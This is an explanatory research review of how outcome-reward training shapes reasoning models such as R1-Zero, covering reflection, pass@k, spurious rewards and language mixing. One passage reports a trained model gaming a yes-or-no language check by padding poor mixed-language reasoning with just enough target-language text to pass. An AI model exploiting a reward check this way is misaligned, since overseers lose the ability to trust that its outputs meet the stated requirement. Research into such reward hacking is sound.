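However, a few points of accuracy can matter a lot when a model is already accurate. In a later experiment, researchers stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found an answer in its reasoning. This saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer, which would exaggerate the loss. Still, the drop is fairly direct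 evidence that the text after the first answer improves accuracy somewhat.

R1-Zero's reward had no penalty for length, which may explain how reflection could become common while seldom changing the answer. A habit that used thousands of extra tokens and corrected one answer in fifty would still have earned more reward on average than stopping early, as long as it rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one and the response stayed within the length limit.

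Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to come from better first answers rather than later reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, so they reflected a great deal before the training began. R1-Zero started with much less reflection and had more to gain from it.

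The study counts as reflection only what comes after a model's first stated answer, so if the model corrects an algebra mistake before then, the correction counts as part of its first try. Better first answers could therefore come partly from better checking along the way. The study shows that models seldom change an answer once they have stated it, but this doesn't establish that reflection seldom helps.

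### Reflective text as training material

Reflective text might also help a model learn, even if it rarely corrects the response that contains it. Kang and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning. They took correct responses that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest responses covered more questions (6,754) than the set with the longest (3,405).

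Models trained on the longest responses scored about 4 points higher on average, despite seeing half as many questions. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. The researchers suggest this is because long responses show a model several ways of solving the same problem. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

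They also varied the share of examples in which reflection corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. This made almost no difference to accuracy or to how often the trained models recovered from a wrong answer. Copying successful corrections evidently isn't enough to teach a model to correct itself. But these models learned by imitation. An outcome reward could work differently because it acts on the model's own mistakes.

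### Whether reversals reflect a change inside the model

A model might write "wait" without any change in its internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same later version of R1 and on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity partway through a response and predict which multiple-choice option it will end up choosing. They compared the probes' predictions with those of another language model that saw only the text written so far.

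On MMLU-Redux, a test of mostly factual questions, the probes could predict the final answer early in the response, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, predictions from both the probes and the text started near chance and improved gradually. The text therefore seems to contribute more to reaching the answer on hard questions, while on easy ones the model often keeps writing after its answer is effectively settled.

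Much of the text was still unnecessary on both tests. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence cut token use by half and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

The reversals were more closely connected to the model's internal state than these savings might suggest. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisations at a rate of 0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract's claim that reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is too strong, because responses without such shifts still had nearly half as many reversals per step.

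In one example, a reversal does seem to matter. The task is to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicts the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90%. At step 38, the text mentions a difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changes along with the written answer.

Such a close match wasn't typical. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues found no such pattern. In GPT-OSS, reversals tended to come before the internal shift instead of after it, and the results changed considerably with the size of the window. Confident responses could also contain fewer reversals because easy questions need fewer of them.

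Other evidence connects reflective words with uncertainty. *Understanding Aha Moments* found that, in small models trained on R1's outputs, sentences with self-reflection tended to have lower probabilities than sentences restating the problem. This is weak support because there are many ways to phrase a doubt and few ways to repeat a given fact. The planted-error test on OLMo-3 is more convincing, since "wait" appeared much more often after mistakes than after correct steps.

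These results make it unlikely that reversals merely imitate human speech, but they don't apply directly to R1-Zero because R1 had also learned from examples of reflection. The probes show only that a model trained this way can use reflective text when its answer is unsettled. To learn whether outcome reward alone produces the same connection, researchers would need to train similar probes on R1-Zero, or stop it from reconsidering in writing and measure how often it then fails.

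## Did the reward create new ability or bring out what the base model could do?

In the models researchers have tested most closely, outcome reward mostly taught the base model to solve reliably what it could already solve occasionally. Given a few hundred attempts per problem, the base model often solves about as many problems as the trained model, and sometimes more. The added reliability still matters, because a correct answer that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Longer training might also produce solutions that a base model would almost never write, but the evidence for that is weaker.

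### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a question in 2% of its samples. Its pass@1 is 0.02, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.99. If training raises that rate to 60%, pass@1 grows 30-fold and pass@256 barely changes. The trained model is far better on its first try, but the base model could already reach a correct solution.

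Benchmarks average over many problems, so a trained model can be ahead of its base model at k = 1 and behind it at k = 256. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, the base model might solve one 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and training might raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero.

| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.5% | 96% |
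| Trained | 45% | 50% |

A loss like this is plausible because training reinforces a rare solution only when it appears in a batch, while updates from other problems keep making the model's most common approaches more likely.

In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

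### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning at values of k up to 1,024. The mathematics models were all zero-RL. Most came from Zeng and colleagues' set, built on Qwen2.5 and Llama. The others were DAPO's model and the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO.

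The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods make models sample correct answers more efficiently, but that the models' abilities remain "bounded by the base model".

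They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. These are the results with GRPO.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
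| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model solved only about 7 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH test problems than the base model at pass@256. On MATH-500 it was slightly ahead, as were the models trained with the five other algorithms tested. The claim that base models consistently do better at large k is therefore too strong for this experiment. The narrowing came later, and by step 450 the model had lost about five points on the Omni-MATH test set.

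Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer base model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At k = 1, the trained model scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%, but at k = 256 they were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6% respectively.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming and in problems with images, but there the RL started from models that developers had already tuned, one of them on R1's reasoning traces, so the results weren't from zero-RL. In a published subset of the programming results, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

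The paper also makes a bolder claim, that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. It supports this partly with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model, averaged over the text's tokens. The trained model's responses to two AIME problems were quite predictable to the base model. But two problems is a tiny sample, and an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. If the base model gives a 1% probability to each of five tokens in a 1,000-token response, those five raise the perplexity by only about 2%, even though the base model's chance of choosing all five is one in ten billion.

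### Lucky guesses and solutions nobody would find

A model can reach a correct answer by luck, and a large k gives it many chances. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem 23% of the time with 256 tries and 64% of the time with 1,024. Base models probably benefit more from these extra chances than trained ones, because their answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 responses to a problem, and the trained model gave 8.0.

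To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind them on the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that looked easy to guess, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

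Checking by hand is also harder than it sounds. One of the two base-model responses that the paper prints as correct answers a problem about 900 residents who own various items. The model first gets a negative number of residents, notices that this is impossible and starts again. Its second attempt also fails, but another approach gives 73, the right answer. The final method is sound, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Because the two errors cancel, the correct answer is poor evidence that the base model can do the arithmetic, though the response is still good evidence that it can reflect.

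The programming results are better evidence against the objection, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base models also have an advantage at large k in programming, though the RL training in those experiments was not zero-RL.

Other critics accept that the solutions are genuine but say that something so rare isn't an ability in any useful sense, since even a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a proof. Yue and colleagues reply that 128 or 1,024 samples are within reach of today's computing budgets. That's true, but someone still has to pick out the correct answer. A benchmark has an answer key for this. A user with a new problem has none and would probably take the most common answer, missing a correct one that appeared only once in 256 samples.

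Both sides have a point because they want to know different things. Pass@1 is much closer to what matters to someone using the model. Pass@256 is more relevant to where the ability came from, since the reward can reinforce only what the model samples, and a solution that appears once in 256 tries is common enough to turn up in a long training run.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' longest run used about 460,000 responses, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. They leave open whether models from much larger runs could overtake the base model at large k. Sampling 32 responses per question instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still did better.

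NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes much longer training, with eight successive runs totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

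These gains show that reinforcement learning can keep improving a model for a long time, but they aren't good evidence of new ability. The report gives average scores and no results at large k. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. On harder kinds of puzzle, the model often improved little, and NVIDIA suggests that it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge and may need more fine-tuning data. The starting model had also learned from R1's reasoning traces, so the training wasn't zero-RL.

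Two papers from 2026 argue that outcome reward can take a model beyond what its base model could do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training improves small steps the model can already do, and that the model then combines them into solutions it couldn't reach before. As a hypothetical example, suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. Any test based on pass@k would count this as a new ability, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

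*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the dead zone described earlier, where the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no training signal. A curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, could get around this by making each set of problems solvable before the model reaches it.

R1-Zero's run could have worked like this to some extent without a deliberate curriculum. As the model improved, it would have started to occasionally solve problems it had never solved before, and the reward for those successes would have given it a signal to learn from. To find out how far this went, researchers could draw a thousand or more samples from both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on recent problems whose answers are hard to guess. Problems that R1-Zero often solved and V3-Base never did would be the best candidates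 for new ability. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had at most 32 billion parameters, so their curves can't replace this test.

### Random and wrong rewards

If a reward that carries no information about correctness improves a model, the reward can't have taught it any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

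| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, for half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But the Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

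Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, which it could not run, and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

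It's less obvious why random rewards would favour any habit, since the positive and negative advantages should cancel out on average. The researchers attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, so clipping limits only its fall, to 72%. A token at 2% is limited in both directions, to 2.4% and 1.6%. Overall, this makes likely tokens likelier. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

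Others dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain from random rewards but attributed it to contamination: the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The model's starting score may also have understated its ability, because the official chat template makes Qwen's base models less accurate. Shao and colleagues themselves found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise that score considerably.

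Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this isn't enough to improve the model. They argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, and that stronger models are more likely to benefit because mistaken rewards harm them less. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a case that this argument can't fully explain. Two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, had different outcomes. The checkpoints differed only by 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which followed almost 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

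Whichever explanation is right, these experiments are a serious problem for studies that attribute a Qwen model's jump in MATH-500 score to the reward. They are a smaller problem for R1-Zero. On AIME 2025, which came after the training data of all the models Shao and colleagues tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. R1-Zero also did well on the Chinese olympiad held after its base model's training data ended. With correct rewards, unlike the others, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

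### Better answers without any training

If training mainly concentrates probability on good responses that the base model already writes, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power such as 4, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This strongly shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones.

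Raising the probabilities of complete responses to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a response can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 60% but leads to six equally likely continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 10%. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to only one continuation. Raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power, as a lower temperature would, favours the first opening by 84% to 16%. Raising the probabilities of the complete responses to the fourth power instead gives the second opening 98%. As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains, the method favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

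Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and deciding whether to keep each new version. They report that this method matched and sometimes beat a model trained with reinforcement learning, without using a reward or changing the base model.

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they compared the method with their own trained models. On MATH-500, the method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three base models, the method recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training. On AIME problems, it did not consistently help.

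The sampler may be partly responsible for the shortfall. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck repeating themselves. The result therefore doesn't prove that the base model lacked good solutions, but it is evidence against the simple view that outcome reward only sharpens the base model's existing preferences, because a method that does exactly that fell well short.

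### Which choices training changes

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a response has to change to produce the gain from training. They ran the base model and the trained model on the same text. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice, and the base model wrote everything else. Taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of its gain on AIME.

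| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The combination solved more problems at k = 256 than the trained model. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The result suggests that the trained model's choices remain useful on some problems it no longer solves on its own, perhaps because its responses have become too similar. Across 16 responses, the base model produced about 16 different versions of the first 300 characters, while the trained model produced only about 3.

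The trained model habitually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with the same word recovered a surprising 35% of the gain. Later tokens taken from the trained model added more than that, but most of this extra benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced them with the base model's own most likely tokens. The trained model's choice of tokens therefore mattered, not just the removal of random sampling at those positions.

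"Wait" was one of those choices. The trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per response and the base model about 0.3 times, or roughly 0.9 and 0.1 times per 1,000 tokens. Outcome reward also made a rare "wait" common in the exception that Kou and colleagues found from the same base model. But forcing "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. In the successful responses the researchers examined, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening and pause words.

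One borrowed "Wait" came right after the model added two totals, and led it to check for double-counting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, though they didn't test this directly. This would fit Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments, which suggested that zero-RL models mostly learn when to use skills they already have.

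In both experiments, the base model could do most of the work once a trained model had made a small number of decisions for it. Neither experiment shows that the base model could have made those decisions unaided. Learning to make them is a real gain from the reward, even if the reward added few new skills.

Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces, by contrast, seems to add abilities that the base model lacked. Steering closed little of the gap for models trained this way. Yue and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs stayed well above its base model as k increased, while the zero-RL model from the same base did not.

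## Why did the model mix languages?

R1-Zero probably mixed Chinese with English because its base model had learned both and its reward did not depend on language. Outcome reward can also make a model reason more in the language it handles best, which may have contributed. There is little evidence that switching languages made R1-Zero more accurate. The DeepSeek experiment that people often cite for such a benefit used a different and much smaller model.

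### Three explanations

The same question had already come up about another reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. In January 2025, users noticed it switching to Chinese in conversations that contained no Chinese. TechSpot reported that Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who suspected that the training data was the cause. Gizmodo quoted an engineer who thought some languages might need fewer tokens or suit certain problems better.

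The simplest explanation is that R1-Zero inherited language mixing from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which learned mostly from Chinese and English text. Nothing in the reward discouraged switching between the two. If this explanation is right, the base model should mix languages before any reinforcement learning. Mixed-language responses should also be correct about as often as other responses to the same question, and a reward for staying in one language should stop the mixing with little loss of accuracy.

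Mixing might instead help the model reach correct answers, perhaps because some ideas can be expressed more briefly or less ambiguously in one language than in the other. Outcome reward would then make mixing more common, and the model should do better when it alternates than when it is restricted to either language.

It's also possible that training shifts the model towards its stronger language. If a model reasons better in English, its English attempts at a Chinese question earn the reward more often, so training makes them more common. Mixed responses would then be a stage on the way to reasoning entirely in English, and restricting the model to one language should lower accuracy only if that is its weaker language.

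If a model does worse when researchers forbid English, either switching between languages helps it reason or it reasons better in English. To tell which, researchers need to compare its mixed-language reasoning with its reasoning in its better language alone.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language:

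language reward = words in the target language / all words

A chain of thought with 900 Chinese words out of 1,000 would score 0.9 if the target language were Chinese. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

The company tested the language reward with an ablation, training the model with and without it. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

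This ablation used the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not R1-Zero. The smaller model has a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and had already learned from DeepSeek's worked examples, so the ablation can't show how a language reward would have affected R1-Zero's performance.

The mistake is easy to make because DeepSeek names the model only in the supplement, while the main text mentions "a slight degradation in the model's performance" when describing R1's training. Jakub Halmeš, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted a version of that passage and called the trade-off between readability and performance noteworthy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, write that discouraging mixing in R1 itself reduced accuracy, and treat this as a sign that mixing may help.

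### What a slight drop in coding supports

Even for the 7-billion-parameter model, the drop in coding scores is weak evidence that mixing languages helps. DeepSeek calls the drop slight, doesn't mention repeating the run, and found no similar loss in mathematics. The language reward could also have lowered coding scores for reasons unrelated to any benefit from mixing.

One possible reason is that DeepSeek's formula makes no exception for code. Programming keywords are mostly English, so a model reasoning about a program in Chinese might lose reward just for writing some of the code. DeepSeek may have excluded code without saying so. Mistral excluded code when training its own reasoning model, as *Magistral* (2025) describes.

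The language reward also competes with the accuracy reward for influence over training. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, 15 are entirely in Chinese, and one is 98% Chinese. With the accuracy reward alone, this question would have no effect on the model. With the language reward added, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, so the mixed response gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer would get in a group with 15 correct ones. The same happens when all 16 responses are wrong, so a lot of training can go into language on questions that provide no signal about accuracy.

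*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar problem. In a training phase that added a language reward to the accuracy reward, between 44% and 82% of all the reward went to wrong responses. The full procedure also included a gate that gave the language reward only when the model solved the task. Final accuracy was about 60% with or without a language reward, but adherence to the target language was 99.8% with it and 8.7% without it, so that model didn't need to switch languages to reach that accuracy.

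Mistral's early runs without language constraints also often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The company translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and gave an extra reward of 0.1 when a classifier judged that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. It reports that this nearly eliminated the mixing and maintained performance on reasoning tasks.

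A model can exploit a language classifier that gives each response a single label. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model trained with a yes-or-no language check and a second reward from a stronger model that judged its reasoning. The trained model often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English, with just enough of the target language to pass the check. DeepSeek's reward is harder to exploit this way because every word in the wrong language lowers it.

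### How often R1-Zero mixed languages

Li and colleagues measured how often R1-Zero and several other models mixed languages. They gave the models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and English, ignored mathematical notation, and counted each switch between Chinese and English text.

| Model | Chinese questions with mixing | Switches per Chinese question | English questions with mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
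| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 4.2% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 0.6% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, R1-Zero mixed languages less often than its base model, and less often than R1, which DeepSeek had specifically trained not to mix them. The researchers suggest that the surprising result with R1 may be explained by their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. R1-Zero may therefore have mixed languages more during training, when DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1.

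The base model's figures support the view that R1-Zero inherited its language mixing. V3-Base already mixed languages, mainly on Chinese questions, as R1-Zero did later. However, Li and colleagues set these figures aside because V3-Base often produced irrelevant text and failed to stop. Some of its switches may have occurred in text unrelated to the problem.

They nevertheless identify reinforcement learning with outcome rewards as the stage that triggers mixing. Their evidence is largely that QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, mixed far more than the Qwen2.5 base model. But they acknowledge that reasoning models usually go through other training too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero differs from V3-Base only by reinforcement learning, and its measured rate of mixing was lower.

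Li and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained on R1's outputs, through GRPO and tested it on English problems.

| Training step | Responses with mixing | Average score with mixing | Average score without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none to score |

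The best evidence that outcome reward can favour mixing languages is that mixed responses scored higher early on and became more common. GRPO would reinforce the higher-scoring responses. Drift towards English can't explain the rise, since the questions were already in English.

By step 1,200, mixed-language responses were doing slightly worse than the others, contrary to the paper's claim that they consistently did better, yet the share of mixed responses still rose to 100%. The samples also look small. All the percentages fit a total of 64 responses per checkpoint, which would leave only nine without mixing at step 1,200. The scores seem to be averages over all the questions, so the early lead of mixed responses could partly reflect which questions the model mixed languages on.

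### Forcing a model to use one language

To test whether mixing languages improves answers, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese questions. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on 118 problems from China's college entrance exam.

The difference may reflect which language the model was stronger in on each benchmark. With no language restriction, it scored slightly higher on MATH-500 when the questions were in English (92.6%, compared with 90.6% in Chinese), and higher on the exam problems when they were in Chinese (87.7%, compared with 84.3% in English). Blocking English lowered its score on MATH-500 and raised it on the exam problems. The model also hardly ever mixed languages on the English MATH-500 questions, yet it did at least as well on them as on the Chinese ones.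 These results fit better with a benefit from using the stronger language than with a benefit from switching between languages.

The model doesn't seem to have chosen the best language for each problem, though. As Li and colleagues note, it also switched to English on the exam problems, where switching made it less accurate. Some of its switches look like fixed habits, such as writing "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English in the middle of Chinese text. Others had a plausible use. In one response, it described division by zero as "undefined", a word that takes one token in English and two in Chinese.

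Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may also have caused some of the damage. If a model has learned to begin its checks with an English phrase, blocking that phrase may disrupt the check, even if a Chinese phrase would have worked just as well had the model been trained to use it. A fairer test would first train the model to reason in Chinese.

They also examined individual switches by generating each response with and without a change of language at a given point. Of 2,670 natural and artificially added switches on the exam problems, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. Changing any word can change the rest of a response, so some answers would have changed even if language didn't matter. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how often that happens.

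Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict which language switches would help and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the exam problems. But each exam test set had only about 24 problems, so a 2.9-point gain is less than one extra correct answer per set. These gains are too small and uncertain to support the paper's conclusion that mixing is a "deliberate strategy".

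*Logic-RL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in experiments on logic puzzles, reporting that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability". But language mixing may be correlated with worse reasoning without causing it. The paper also links the word "recheck" to worse performance and suggests that the model uses it when unsure of its answer. A model might switch languages for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched completely to another language mostly when it was stuck on a hard problem, and that it often still failed afterwards.

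### Drift towards the stronger language

The clearest evidence of drift comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). The researchers translated GSM8K's school mathematics problems into five languages and used GRPO to train three small models on each translation separately. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so the runs weren't zero-RL. The table shows six of the 15 combinations.

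| Model | Language of the questions | Accuracy | Words in that language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |

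In seven of the 15 combinations, the model almost stopped using the language of the questions and reasoned mostly in English. The paper calls this cross-lingual collapse. Accuracy rose by 17 to 45 points in these seven and by 1 to 16 points in the other eight. Some of that difference is due to OLMo-2, which learned mainly from English text. It collapsed in all five languages, and its low starting scores left more room to improve. Llama's results in Thai show that a model can improve a lot without switching to English.

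This drift depends on the model occasionally answering in English, which gives GRPO English answers to reinforce. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 kept Llama's reasoning about 81% Ukrainian, presumably because it produced English less often, but its accuracy after training was 65.6% instead of 70.9%. A language reward also prevented the drift, again with a smaller gain in accuracy.

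Harder training problems made language drift more likely. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept reasoning in Korean when it trained on GSM8K alone. When it also trained on harder problems, the share of Korean words in its GSM8K responses fell to 14.5%.

Other work also suggests that staying in one language lowers a model's accuracy more when the model knows that language less well. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models reason in the language of the question by starting the chain of thought with a sentence in that language. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs did 5% of its reasoning in French when instructed to use French, and 97% when its reasoning was started in French. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 73% to 75%. In Bengali, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 56% to 34%.

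Training can reduce the disadvantage of reasoning in languages other than English. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that after sustained training to reason in the language of the question, models still did better when reasoning in English, but by less than earlier studies had reported. It also notes that a language reward works only if the model already uses the target language sometimes. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that mixed-language reasoning was more likely to lead to a correct answer when English was the main language. This is only a correlation, but it too suggests that the benefit comes from English rather than from switching languages.

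R1-Zero was less likely to drift into English because it was strong in both languages. It scored 92.8% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 88.8% on MMLU, a broadly similar test in English. Llama and Qwen2.5, which had also learned from a lot of Chinese text, barely moved away from Chinese in the GSM8K experiments. In Li and colleagues' test, the finished R1-Zero still answered most Chinese questions without mixing languages, so it hadn't switched entirely to English.

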